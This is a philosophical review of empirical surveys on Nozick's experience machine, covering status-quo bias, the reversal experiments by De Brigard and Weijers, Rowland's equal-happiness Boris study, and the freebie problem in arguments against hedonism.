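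A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might be conscious, and Chalmers thinks it could be. If so, a machine that fully simulated the user's companions to make them convincing might create real companions, and the user would not be alone. For the user to be alone, we have to imagine crude figures and a machine that interferes with his judgment so that he does not notice they are crude. That gives him another reason to object, because people may want control over their own reasoning whether or not their beliefs are true.

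### Outcomes a person never learns about

To many philosophers, the deceived businessman's life seems worse than it felt. The economists Arrieta Zefferino and Lukas Bolte tested whether other people also think that someone's welfare can depend on facts he will never discover. They registered their design in advance in *Red or Blue Pill?* (2023) and reported the results in *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* (2024).

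In the registered design, each participant chooses for another participant, Alex, who will get two economics books, one by Paul Milgrom and one by Al Roth. The books contain either original handwritten notes from the authors to Alex or fake ones. He prefers the originals, but once he has the books, neither he nor anyone else can tell which kind they are. He is also due a bonus he does not expect. Participants make twelve choices that show how much of this bonus, up to $50, they would give up on his behalf to get him the originals. They do this once assuming Alex will learn which books he got and once assuming he never will. The researchers planned to recruit 1,500 people online and, for some of them, to vary how likely Alex thinks it is that he has the originals.

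Let *K* be the amount a participant would give up when Alex will know, and *U* the amount when he will not. Someone who thinks only Alex's beliefs affect his welfare should set *U* at zero, because the originals then don't benefit him. Someone who thinks his beliefs make no difference should set *U* equal to *K*. If both the originals and his beliefs matter, *U* should usually fall between zero and *K*.

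According to the 2024 abstract, 42% of participants treated welfare as independent of beliefs, 22% treated it as determined by beliefs alone, and 29% cared about both beliefs and reality. So 71% gave some weight to what Alex really had, and the average participant also valued accurate beliefs. The 22% who considered only beliefs are too many to dismiss as confused, and they judged roughly as a mental-state theorist would.

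The study has an advantage over surveys about the machine, because nothing in it is frightening or futuristic and nobody has to leave a family behind. However, a note in a book matters much less than a marriage, and participants may have chosen for reasons unconnected with Alex's welfare. Some may have disliked deceiving him with forged notes, and others may have thought they should respect his wishes whether or not this did him any good. Participants also knew that Alex wanted the originals, so a desire theorist can explain their choices as easily as someone who thinks reality is good for people regardless of what they want.

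Another question in the registered design helps separate contact with reality from getting what one wants. A government taxes a man named John $100 to help flooded families in a town in Arkansas. John never hears about the flood, but would gladly have paid if he had. Participants say whether the tax makes him better or worse off. It seems strained to call him better off, even though the money went where he would have wanted it to go. Alex owns the books and reads the notes, and if they are originals then Milgrom and Roth did write to him, whereas John's only connection with the families is the $100 he was taxed.

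## Status-quo bias and other influences on the answer

Nozick's story cannot show whether people refuse the machine because they want contact with reality or because they are attached to their present lives, since the reader always starts out in reality. Philosophers began rewriting the story in the 1990s to separate the two motives, and since 2010 they have tested the new versions on students, paid online participants and other philosophers.

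### When attachment to the present is a bias

In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define status-quo bias as an inappropriate or irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. They cite evidence from psychology and economics. In one experiment, researchers rewarded students for filling in a questionnaire with either a decorated mug or a large bar of Swiss chocolate, assigned at random, then let them swap. About half the students should have received the reward they liked less, but about 90% kept what they had. In another study, Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other customers had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% kept it and 5.8% chose the reliable one.

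Bostrom and Ord count a preference for the status quo as a bias only if it is inappropriate. They concede that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, in which case keeping them was sensible. They set this possibility aside because they are writing about ethics, where the task is to judge which outcome is better, not to report what one likes. But the question about the machine concerns what is good for the person choosing, and her attachments may well affect that. So a preference for one's present life is not automatically a bias, and much of the later dispute is about whether people who have this preference are making a mistake.

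Bostrom and Ord's reversal test is a way to detect status-quo bias. Suppose someone thinks it would be bad to raise human intelligence. We then ask her whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she is claiming that the present level is better than anything slightly above or below it, which would be quite a coincidence. Unless she can explain why, there is reason to suspect that she favours the present level only because it is the present level. She may have a good explanation, however. The cost of switching can outweigh the benefits, as it might if the United States adopted metric units, or the change may risk much more than it could gain. Bostrom and Ord add that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and plugging into the experience machine for life is about as large a change as a person could make.

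Applied strictly, Bostrom and Ord's test would consider both an increase and a decrease in a single quantity, such as how much of a person's life rests on illusion. Most people who would refuse a life of complete illusion would presumably be glad to have fewer illusions than they do now. If so, they are not claiming that the present amount is ideal, and they pass the test. Philosophers have mostly applied a different test to the machine, which keeps the same two options but swaps which one is the starting point. The EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes this test from Bostrom and Ord's.

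### Starting on the machine

Adam Kolber proposed this reversed scenario in 1994. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as one in which the reader is already on a machine and has to decide whether to get off and lose a good deal of pleasure. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene independently suggested the same reversal in 2001. In Greene's story, you wake up in a white room in 2659 and learn that the life you remember is a program you selected about forty years ago. The company interrupts its clients every ten years to make sure they are satisfied, and you have already chosen three times to continue. If you continue again, you will forget the interruption and return to your friends and projects. Kolber and Greene both guessed that most people would refuse to plug in and also refuse to unplug.

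Suppose a person places value *r* on contact with reality, value *h* on the extra happiness she expects from the machine, and extra weight *s* on whichever life she has now. She refuses Nozick's offer if *r* + *s* > *h*. If she is already on the machine, she stays when *h* + *s* > *r*. When *r* and *h* differ by less than *s*, she refuses both to enter the machine and to leave it. But if *r* is greater than *h* + *s*, she chooses reality wherever she starts.

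Loss aversion is one likely source of *s*. According to Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, people value a prospective gain about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Someone who weighs her options this way would need the machine to offer about twice as much as it takes away. However, *s* could also include reasonable concerns, such as caring about her friends, and the reversed scenario cannot separate these concerns from loss aversion.

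Felipe De Brigard tested the idea in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). His participants were undergraduates who had not studied philosophy, according to The Chronicle of Higher Education. They imagined a visitor telling them that they had spent their whole lives on an experience machine by mistake and offering to unplug them. One group of 24 heard nothing about their real lives. Another 24 heard that they were really inmates in a maximum-security prison, and another 24 heard that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco. De Brigard also ran a second neutral version, in which students heard only that their real lives were nothing like the lives they had known.

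| What the students heard about their real life | Stayed on the machine | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| They are in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| They are multimillionaire artists in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| Nothing | 46% | 54% |
| It is nothing like the life they have known | 59% | 41% |

The prison result has become the best known, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its 13% as if it were the result for the reversed scenario in general. But the prison result is the least informative of the four, because a hedonist would expect people to avoid prison, and so would someone who thinks people prefer to keep what they already have. Nozick could expect it too, since he never claimed that contact with reality outweighs any amount of misery.

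The Monaco scenario is much better evidence for De Brigard. Leaving the machine would have given the students contact with reality and apparently a more pleasant life, yet half of them chose to stay. De Brigard concluded that they valued their status quo even though it was virtual. Neither a love of pleasure nor a love of reality seems to explain their choice, though a millionaire's life may not appeal to everyone.

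The students who heard nothing about their real lives had no particular reason to expect more pleasure outside. If they had cared only about pleasure and keeping the life they had, few should have chosen to leave, but 54% did. Some may have left out of curiosity. When life outside would be unfamiliar, only 41% chose to leave, which De Brigard took as further evidence that people prefer the status quo. But in a group of 24, that drop is about three students, and the difference between hearing about Monaco and hearing nothing is one student.

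De Brigard did not give his students Nozick's original story, so he could not measure how much the reversal changed their answers. His results are usually compared with those in Weijers (2014), *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, where 66 of 79 students refused Nozick's machine. The comparison here uses De Brigard's version in which students were told nothing about their real lives. If one population had given both sets of answers, and nobody would both plug in and unplug, as in the model above, then 54% would choose reality from either starting point, 16% would choose the machine from either, and the remaining 30% would keep whatever they had.

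These figures are very rough. With 24 students, the margin of error on the 54% is about 20 points either way. De Brigard's story also doesn't promise a blissful life on the machine, so his students gave up less by leaving than Nozick's user would. The true share of people who would keep whatever they had may therefore be higher than 30%. Weijers compares his own result with the prison version, which makes the difference look much larger, but he warns that nobody can say how much of that difference comes from using different students and different conditions.

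Rowland (2017), following Weijers, points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that the machine is the status quo in De Brigard's story, so any bias that favoured reality in Nozick's version now favours the machine. Reversing the story can show that the starting point matters, but even a perfect comparison of the two versions would not show how an unbiased person would answer.

### Friends and family

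Someone who leaves the machine in De Brigard's story also leaves everyone she knows. In *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011), Basil Smith argued that this makes staying reasonable. People rationally prefer to keep things of value, such as relationships and familiar places, and a researcher who sees only that they stayed will mistake this preference for an irrational attachment to the present. Bostrom and Ord would have to take the objection seriously, since they allow that the drawbacks of a change can justify keeping things as they are.

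A reversed story in Weijers's earlier paper is especially open to this objection. You are at a conference on the experience machine when someone tells you that you are on one, and offers you one pill that will take you to reality and another that will send you back with no memory of the trip. Reality turns out to be much like the world you know, but a little duller. Nearly all your friends and relatives are either on their own machines or do not exist, and the man who should be your father is not the person you know as Dad. In Weijers's experience, far more people choose the machine in this story than in Nozick's. He attributes the difference to status-quo bias, but if you stay in reality you lose almost everyone you love, and most people would think that a good reason to go back.

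Smith surveyed participants from two countries and a wider range of backgrounds. One of his scenarios resembled De Brigard's second neutral version but put more emphasis on having to start life again in reality, and 71% stayed on the machine, compared with De Brigard's 59%. In another scenario, people and surroundings would be recreated in reality, so participants would lose nothing by leaving. Weijers accepts that Smith's experiments show how the loss of relationships may make status-quo bias look considerably stronger in De Brigard's results than it is, although he thinks a non-negligible bias would remain. But in the scenario without losses, anyone with the slightest preference for reality will choose it, so that choice is weak evidence of how much reality matters to people.

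Smith's explanation makes the wish to stay more reasonable, but it gives Nozick's view little support. The friends whom De Brigard's students would lose are part of a computer program. If the students stayed for those friends, knowing they were simulated, then the students preferred simulated company to reality. Some students may have assumed that their friends were real people using the same machine. In *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asks whether relationships have to continue in reality or only in a person's experience, and notes that the answer may determine whether the preference for keeping them is a bias.

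Smith also doubted that surveys could settle anything, because a person filling in a form cannot adopt the state of mind of someone who really faces the choice. Weijers replied in *We Can Test the Experience Machine* (2012), and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that respondents' detachment is an advantage, since strong emotion is more likely to distort a judgment about value than to improve it. That is a good answer if the survey asks which life is better for a person. If it asks what people would do when actually offered the machine, Smith is surely right that a questionnaire is a poor guide.

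His complaint about representativeness is harder to dismiss than the encyclopedia suggests. The encyclopedia argues that student samples were good enough because the researchers were challenging philosophers' use of intuitions, not measuring what people in general think. But any claim about how much of the refusal comes from bias depends on who answers. Weijers compares Smith's 71% with De Brigard's 59% and attributes most of the gap to the wording, which gives some reassurance about the samples.

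### What students said about their refusal

Weijers handed out his surveys in August 2012 to four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios, made a choice and gave a reason for it.

He classed 34% of the refusals of Nozick's machine as imaginative resistance, meaning that the reader fails to accept something the story stipulates. A student who refuses because the machine might break down, or because life on it would be predictable, has not answered Nozick's question. Another 10% showed what he called overactive imagination, including the disputed answer that the machine seems scary or unnatural.

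Weijers's earlier paper explains why telling people to assume the machine works may not be enough. He uses Woodward and Allman's account, on which an intuition is a feeling produced by fast, unconscious comparison with past experience. A reader who has never encountered an infallible machine will draw on her memories of ordinary ones, which fail. A very short story makes the problem worse, because the memories that fill its gaps bring in irrelevant details. She cannot detect any of this by introspection, since only the final feeling is conscious.

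Imaginative resistance cannot account for most of the refusals. Of the 66 students who refused, Weijers classed the reasons of about 22 as imaginative resistance and those of about 7 as overactive imagination. Excluding those 29 students leaves 37 who refused and 13 who accepted, so 74% still refused. This calculation favors acceptance, because it keeps every student who accepted even though some of them may have misread the story too. But people often make up reasons after the fact, and Weijers acknowledges that the reasons his students gave may not be what moved them. A student who wrote about breakdowns, for example, may have refused out of a vague dislike of change.

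### The stranger who had lived both lives

Changing the story is more reliable than interpreting people's reasons. In Weijers's own scenarios, the reader remembers an earlier visit to an experience machine, which gave her an unpredictable and far more enjoyable life that felt entirely real. She must assume that the machines always work perfectly, ignore the effects on family, friends and society, and say what would be best for the person choosing.

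His final scenario concerns a stranger named Boris, who has just learned that he has spent half his life on an experience machine, switching regularly between it and reality without noticing. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened on the machine, and nearly all of his least enjoyable ones happened in reality. He must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and he will not remember choosing. Of the 77 students who read about Boris, 54.5% thought he should choose the machine. Only 16% had been willing to plug into Nozick's machine.

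Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks the shift into three parts by comparing neighbouring versions of the story.

| Change to the story | Increase in those choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Removing irrelevant factors, such as breakdowns and duties to others | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of oneself | 12 points |
| Giving the stranger a life already split between machine and reality | 12 points |

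The total is about 40 points, or 38 if calculated from the student counts in the 2014 paper. The largest part comes from removing irrelevant factors and has little to do with attachment to the present. That part would lower the share who refuse to roughly two-thirds, not far from the 74% that remain after excluding students with mistaken reasons.

Only the split life directly neutralizes the status quo. Choosing for a stranger may also reduce the bias, as Weijers partly intended, because the reader has no stake in keeping a stranger's life as it is. But people could also be more willing to put a stranger on the machine because the tank frightens them less when someone else is in it, or because pleasure seems a safe choice for a man whose ambitions they don't know. In the 2018 slides, Weijers tentatively puts the effect of status-quo bias at 25%, which is about the combined effect of the two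 changes.

On Weijers's figures, the bias accounts for between 12 and 24 points of an 84% refusal rate, or between a seventh and a little over a quarter of it. Even the lower figure may be too high. Boris's divided life makes both options equally familiar to him, but the story also mentions that nearly all his best experiences happened on the machine, which reminds readers how much pleasure is at stake. The samples are also too small for a precise estimate. A 12-point gap between two groups of about 80 students has a margin of error of around 15 points. When Weijers ran an earlier version in 2011, 75 of 124 students chose the machine for a stranger with a divided life, and 45 of 93 chose it for one without. That gap was also 12 points, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even on a test that looks for a difference in only one direction.

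When Weijers neutralized the status quo and everything else he thought irrelevant, students were almost evenly divided about a machine life they knew to be vastly more enjoyable, and 45% thought reality would be better for Boris. De Brigard's conclusion that attachment to the status quo explains the refusal is therefore too strong. Hedonists still have to explain the 45%, although the overwhelming agreement Nozick counted on was largely a product of how he told the story.

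Those who chose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists either. Rowland suggests that many of them value contact with reality but value a large amount of pleasure more. Rowland also reports that over 90% chose reality for Boris when the two lives were equally happy.

### Whether philosophers answer more carefully

Philosophers might hope that their training protects them from such influences, because they are used to strange cases and know they should accept what a thought experiment stipulates. If it does, surveys of first-year students don't undermine the judgments philosophers have made about the machine since 1974.

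Löhr's 2018 survey gave several versions of the experience machine to philosophers and laypeople. The philosophers answered inconsistently across the versions and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, failures of imagination affected 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople who did.

These percentages depend on what counts as a failure. The philosopher who could not ignore her husband and son had probably imagined the machine without difficulty. Her refusal is still poor evidence against hedonism, but it would be unfair to conclude that nearly half of the philosophers who chose reality could not understand the scenario.

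The encyclopedia also raises the concern that many philosophers learned the textbook answer before considering the case for themselves. In Weijers's study, the answers of philosophy and marketing students did not differ significantly, but first-year students have had little time to pick up either philosophical skills or the consensus answer.

### When everyone else has plugged in

One way to follow up Smith's objection is to change what happens to a person's relationships while still having her start in reality. Weijers tried this in 2018 with American participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. In the basic version, each machine serves a single user, who will never again meet a real person but will experience enhanced versions of all her favourite people. The choice is permanent, and the question is again what would be best for her, ignoring the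 effects on others. Of 140 participants, 42% said they should accept.

Weijers calls this a clean version of Nozick's original, and it does remove many of its distractions. The acceptance rate is more than twice the 16% he found among students. The comparison again involves different people as well as different wording, and the American participants answered six years later.

Another 101 participants read the same story, with the addition that all of their family, friends and dependants had already accepted places on machines of their own. The participant would never be in contact with them again, whether she plugged in or not, but on the machine she would have the experience of being with them. In this group, 68% accepted.

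The 26-point increase is larger than either of the changes in the 2014 series that might reduce status-quo bias. A bias towards one's present surroundings cannot easily explain it, because the participant in the second story cannot keep her present life. If she refuses the machine, she stays in reality but loses everyone she knows. Much of the refusal in the basic version therefore seems to come from attachment to particular people, as Smith suspected.

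The percentages do not support Weijers's summary that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable, because they measure how many people changed their answer, not how much they valued reality. The loss of relationships is also not the only thing that changed. A world without one's family and friends is much less happy, so a hedonist would expect more people to plug in. The participant may also feel less guilty about leaving, regardless of what the instructions tell her to ignore. And if everyone she trusts has chosen the machine, she may take that as evidence that it is a good choice.

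The 32% who still refused the machine would stay in a world with less pleasure and none of the people they love. Some of them presumably value contact with reality a great deal, though others may have distrusted the machine or wanted to keep their homes.

Weijers also looked at who refused. In the basic version, each extra point of interest in virtual reality, on a seven-point scale, was associated with about 37% lower odds of refusing. Participants who had often felt depressed in the past week were also more likely to plug in, while those who scored higher on a measure of flourishing were more likely to refuse. This makes sense if people compare the machine with their own lives. But Weijers tested many such variables without correcting for the number of tests, which he admits was a fishing expedition, and most of these patterns disappeared in the version where the participants' families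 had plugged in. In that version, people with supportive and rewarding relationships were more likely to accept the machine, perhaps because they had the most to lose by staying behind.

In the 2019 slides, Weijers then asked whether people would rather keep their relationships or their surroundings. Suppose every other human is gone. You can stay in the places you know, or plug into an equally pleasant simulation of your old relationships. Weijers expected his audience to choose the simulated people, and concluded that reality matters less than people do. He had no survey results for this case, and the answer is less obvious than he assumed. A widow might well prefer an empty house to a simulation of her husband, even if she would be unable to tell that he was simulated.

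### Pills, pure pleasure and virtual worlds

Hindriks and Douven (2018) wanted a choice less artificial than Nozick's and less disruptive than being wired to a machine. They compared a short version of his story with two others, one about an experience pill, which makes a person's experiences pleasant, and one about a pill that improves her overall functioning. In their studies, 29% of participants said they would plug into the machine, 53% would take the experience pill and 89% the functioning pill.

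The jump from 29% to 53% may reflect how much the tank and the electrodes put people off, but it may also reflect the fact that the experience pill leaves a person in the world. She still sees her friends and does her job, and only her feelings about them change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore treats the pill as a different thought experiment, about whether feelings should be appropriate to a person's situation. If contact with reality matters, we would expect more people to accept a pill that preserves it, so the result fits Nozick's view as well as it fits his critics'.

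Nearly nine in ten people would take the functioning pill even though it would change them, perhaps considerably. This suggests that people don't resist every departure from the status quo. They could still have some status-quo bias, since a pill that makes them more capable threatens little that they already value. The bias may be strongest when a change requires people to give something up, as we would expect if it comes from loss aversion.

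Kelly Inglis's *The Universal Pure Pleasure Machine* (2021) describes a machine that produces only pleasure, without simulating a world, and has all of humanity plugged into it. Only 5.3% of respondents thought this would be a good future to achieve, and Inglis took the result as a refutation of hedonism.

The machine has one advantage over Nozick's as a test, which is that dislike of deception cannot explain the refusal. Its users have no experiences of friends or achievements, so they are not deceived about them. They resemble Smart's electrode operator, except that they do not go to work in the morning. The very low figure suggests that people care about what their experiences contain as well as how pleasant they are, but a mental-state theorist who is not a hedonist can agree with that. Respondents also had to judge the future of the species, which involves art, children and the survival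 of civilization, so a hedonist about well-being can say that they were not thinking about how good life would be for each person. Hardly anyone can imagine pure pleasure, so imaginative resistance should also be severe here.

*Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) again argues that psychological factors may explain the reluctance to plug in, and cites risk aversion alongside status-quo bias. Risk aversion is a plausible addition, because people in both Nozick's case and De Brigard's unknown-reality case would exchange a life they understand for one they do not. It is also easier to defend than status-quo bias, because refusing out of caution is reasonable if a bad outcome would do more harm than a good outcome would do good.

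De Brigard also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, an online world where users find meaning and fulfilment. Unlike Nozick's user, however, they know they are in a virtual world and interact with real people. Their experience suggests that a good life does not require physical surroundings, but it does not show that people don't mind whether their friends exist. His title also claims more than his survey can support, since 54% of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave the machine.

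## Two lives that feel the same

In Nozick's story, and in most of the surveys that followed it, the machine offers more pleasure than reality does. Someone who accepts may be a hedonist, or may value reality but value the extra pleasure more, and someone who refuses may just be attached to her present life. To avoid these ambiguities, some philosophers instead describe two lives that feel exactly alike, one in reality and one on a machine, and ask which is better for the person living it. Anyone who thinks that only experience matters has to answer that neither life is better.

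### Crisp's case and Lin's argument

The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp described two such lives in 2006. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, life A is pleasant, rich and autonomously chosen, and includes writing a great novel, making important scientific discoveries, and having courage, wit and love. Life B feels the same throughout, but the person spends it on an experience machine. Most people apparently judge that A is better. Crisp is a prominent hedonist, so he was describing a problem for his own view. In a later essay, *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, he still thinks the best way to put the objection is that hedonists must accept that a life on the machine is no worse than a real life with the same amount of pleasure.

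Lin turned the comparison into an argument. Suppose that A and B have experientially identical lives, but B is on a machine and has nobody who cares about him or depends on him. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), who criticize the argument in *Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems*, state it like this:

1. A's life is higher in well-being than B's.
2. If hedonism is true, A's life is not higher in well-being than B's.
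3. So hedonism is false.

The argument works equally well against any other mental-state theory, because A and B have the same experiences. But a defender of Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism can deny the second premise.

Lin claims that status-quo bias cannot affect the comparison, because neither A nor B switches from one kind of life to another. The argument also contains no claim about whether anyone would or should plug in, or about what people desire or value, so Baber's complaint that the thought experiment presupposes a desire theory does not apply. B leaves no family behind, and because the comparison covers whole lives, the reader does not have to trust a machine with her own future.

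Kagan's deceived businessman belongs to the same kind of comparison, but in his story his wife cheats and his business partner embezzles. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, suspects that disgust at the wife and partner affects people's judgment of how well the man's life went for him. People may also find it hard to believe that he never noticed anything, or may think him a fool for it. In Nozick's case, by contrast, the machine's operators mean well, and the machine is good enough to fool anyone.

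In Crisp's pair, however, B lacks real action, real relationships and true beliefs all at once, so the comparison cannot show which of them matters. Crisp thinks the machine is a distraction. Replying to a reader of his essay, he says a critic could instead compare two people with the same net pleasure, only one of whom has a great deal of knowledge. He also argues that many of the missing goods could exist in a shared virtual world, where climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro might take as much planning, skill and risk as climbing the real one. This argument is a good reason not to conclude from the comparison that reality as such is good for people, but it does not help the hedonist, who has to deny that any of the things B lacks is good in itself.

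### Whether moral judgment intrudes

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer raised a different objection to Crisp's comparison. A's life is morally better because, unlike B's, it contributes something to the world. They think this moral difference influences people's judgments about which life is better for the person living it.

Lin calls this charge "unreasonable", but Buscicchi thinks it may well be right. He borrows the example of Becky, a scientist whose research will lead to a cure for cancer, and compares her with a second Becky whose identical experience comes from a machine. Only the first Becky will help anybody, which makes it hard to consider only how things went for Becky herself.

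The charge is plausible for Becky and for Crisp's scientist, but a critic of hedonism can easily change the example to two hermits who each spend fifty contented years watching birds and never affect another person. One watches real birds, and the other watches birds that a machine generates as he looks at them. If the first life still seems better for the man who lives it, his contribution to the world cannot be the reason. Some people might still admire the first hermit more, but that admiration is a much weaker influence than the thought of cancer patients.

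### Equal happiness for Boris

Rowland tested people's judgments with a new version of Weijers's story about Boris, the stranger who has spent half his life on a machine. The 81 participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, read that half of Boris's most enjoyable experiences had happened on the machine and half in reality. He now had to choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he would die if he did not choose. The machine would not break down, and Boris knew before choosing that both lives would be equally long and happy. Participants had to say what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring his family, his friends and society.

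Of the 81 participants, 73 said Boris should choose the real life and eight said he should choose the machine. Seven of those eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasurable. Only one participant chose the machine without an obvious slip or a misreading of the story.

The result is striking, and moral intrusion probably doesn't explain much of it, since the story doesn't mention any good that Boris might do. But Rowland told participants only that the two lives would be equally happy, not that they would feel the same in every respect. A mental-state theorist who values self-understanding, for example, could suppose that Boris would have more of it in reality. The survey is therefore better evidence against hedonism than against mental-state theories in general.

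A more common criticism is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist should say. Buscicchi writes in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this mistake "severely undermines" the study. He is a little more forgiving in his thesis, where he notes that Rowland also analysed participants' explanations.

Rowland credits the objection to an anonymous referee and answers it with those explanations. Only one of the 73 people who chose reality said it made no difference which life Boris picked, and most participants said that reality matters in itself. Rowland adds that people who thought the lives equally good should have ticked the two boxes about equally often. If all eight who chose the machine had been indifferent, we would expect about eight more indifferent people among the 73, which would make about a fifth of the whole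 sample indifferent. The explanations suggest the true number was much lower.

The encyclopedia's verdict is too harsh because it leaves out these explanations. But Rowland's point about equal ticking assumes that people who see no clear difference answer at random. Someone who is nearly sure the lives are equally good, but suspects that reality might count for something, would have a reason to tick reality every time.

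### Pleasure-weighted non-hedonism

The students who chose Weijers's far more enjoyable machine for Boris may have held what Rowland calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. On this view, living in reality is good for people in itself, but pleasure is a greater good, so a very pleasant life on the machine is better than a real life with far less pleasure.

Leaving biases aside, a person who holds this view favours reality when the value she places on it (*r*) exceeds the value of the machine's extra happiness (*h*). In Rowland's story *h* is zero, so any positive *r* is enough, and 90% favoured reality. In Weijers's story *h* is large, and only about 45% did. If one population had given both sets of answers, about 45% would value reality more than a great deal of extra happiness, and another 45% would value it less than that but more than nothing. The remaining 10% would place no value on it,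 though most of those who chose the machine in Rowland's survey seem to have misread the story or ticked the wrong box. These figures are rough because Weijers surveyed students and Rowland people online.

Rowland also finds support in De Brigard's surveys, where far more students stayed on the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. But a hedonist would expect that difference too, and pleasure-weighted non-hedonism cannot explain why half the students turned down Monaco. It also does not explain why so few students would plug into Nozick's machine when a majority chose the machine for Boris. To explain these answers, Rowland still needs status-quo bias, attachment to friends or some of the other influences Weijers described.

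Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people decide whether to plug in by calculating what they would gain and lose, not by directly intuiting what is valuable. People can therefore disagree about plugging in without disagreeing about what is good for them. A small change to the story can also reverse someone's answer by changing what she would gain or lose, even though her values stay the same.

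Stevenson connects this to a distinction between two dimensions of well-being. In Stevenson (2018), *Playing the Hand You're Dealt*, how a person is "going" depends on the state of her life, whether or not she brought it about. How she is "doing" depends on how well she responds to her circumstances, much as a poker player can play a bad hand well. If well-being has both dimensions, two people could agree about how Boris would fare on each but weigh them differently. Unlike Rowland, Stevenson does not need to assume that most people rank pleasure above reality.

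Stevenson also complains that the surveys by De Brigard and Weijers offered participants only two options, so they could not say that they didn't know, found the choice difficult or were unsure of their answer. This matters if people calculate their answers, because someone who finds the two options almost equal ticks the same box as someone who finds the choice easy.

### The freebie problem

Comparing equally pleasant lives removes the trade-off between pleasure and reality, and Weijers (2018), in *The freebie problem*, thinks this makes the comparison useless. Weijers and Nicholls describe the problem as arising when two cases are identical except that one includes an extra good without requiring any sacrifice. A reasonable person is never completely certain that hedonism is true, so she should prefer the life that includes reality, in case reality has value. Her preference then shows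 only that she is not certain reality is worthless.

A small doubt about hedonism is enough to favor the real life. Suppose a person is 95% confident in hedonism, a figure Weijers and Nicholls tentatively suggest. The other numbers are invented for illustration. Both lives contain 100 units of pleasure, and if hedonism is false, contact with reality is worth another 10 units. The expected value of the real life is then 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 110 = 100.5, compared with 100 for the simulated life.

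| Life | Value if hedonism is true (95%) | Value if reality matters (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real life, 100 units of pleasure | 100 | 110 | 100.5 |
| Machine, 100 units of pleasure | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machine, 110 units of pleasure | 110 | 110 | 110 |

She should choose reality over the equally pleasant machine, although she is almost sure that reality adds nothing. If the machine offers 110 units, she should choose the machine. Anything more than half a unit of extra pleasure would change her choice. Buscicchi makes the same point about the equal case without numbers. If reality has no value in itself, the two lives are equally good, and if it does have value, the real life is better, so the real life is never the worse choice.

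Buscicchi compares this to asking whether someone would rather have a house or a house with health insurance. Nearly everyone would take the insurance, but we learn little from that about how much they value it. To find out, we should offer them a choice between a large house without insurance and a medium-sized house with it. Similarly, Nozick's original story was informative because people seemed to be giving up a great deal of pleasure for reality.

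Such a trade does not completely remove the problem. Suppose the person who is 95% confident in hedonism thinks that reality, if it matters at all, is worth 300 units. Its expected value is then 0.05 × 300 = 15 units, so she should turn down a machine that offers only 10 extra units of pleasure. She would be giving up pleasure for something she considers almost certainly worthless. Weijers and Nicholls accept that the amount of extra pleasure needed to avoid the problem depends on how confident one can reasonably be in a theory of value.

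Weijers also argues that if philosophers accept comparisons that add a good to one life and take nothing away, they will become pluralists about every question of value. A critic of desire theories, for example, can describe two lives in which a person gets everything she wants but enjoys it in only one. Nearly everyone will prefer the life she enjoys. Buscicchi makes the same kind of comparison using the philosopher John Finnis's list of goods, which includes knowledge, play and friendship but not pleasure. Adding pleasure makes a life with those goods more attractive, and a critic could keep adding goods as long as anyone found them plausible.

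This is less absurd than it sounds, because pleasure may well belong on the list. A critic also can't add just anything. Hardly anyone would prefer a life in a world with an even number of grains of sand to the same life in a world with an odd number, so people do distinguish free extras that seem good for someone from those that don't.

### Judging a life and choosing one

Lin asks which life is better, which is a different question from which life to choose. Suppose two envelopes hold the same amount of cash, except that one has a small chance of containing an extra note. You should take that one, but if asked which envelope contains more money, you should say that they probably contain the same amount. Similarly, a person who is 95% confident in hedonism should choose the real life, but she has no reason to assert that it is better. So if people judge that A's life is better than B's,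 caution alone does not explain their judgment.

Weijers and Nicholls anticipate this reply and say that choosing a life, preferring it and intuitively valuing it more are effectively equivalent in most cases, but they are not equivalent for someone who is hedging. A better response is that people may fail to distinguish these questions, even if they ought to. Buscicchi suggests that fast, intuitive thinking favours getting more over getting less, particularly when getting more does not require a trade. Someone might therefore feel that A's life is better only because it has something extra.

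That is possible, but Buscicchi doesn't claim that this happened in Rowland's survey. He says he is not trying to explain why 90% chose reality, only to show that it was the rational choice. To discredit their judgment, he would need evidence that people were hedging or responding merely to the presence of an extra. It seems unlikely that most participants were near-certain hedonists playing it safe.

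Lin's reply is less effective against Rowland's survey, which asked what Boris should choose. If participants had been hedging, we would expect them to write in their explanations that Boris had nothing to lose, but most wrote that reality matters in itself. Although people are not always right about their own reasons, these explanations count in Rowland's favour.

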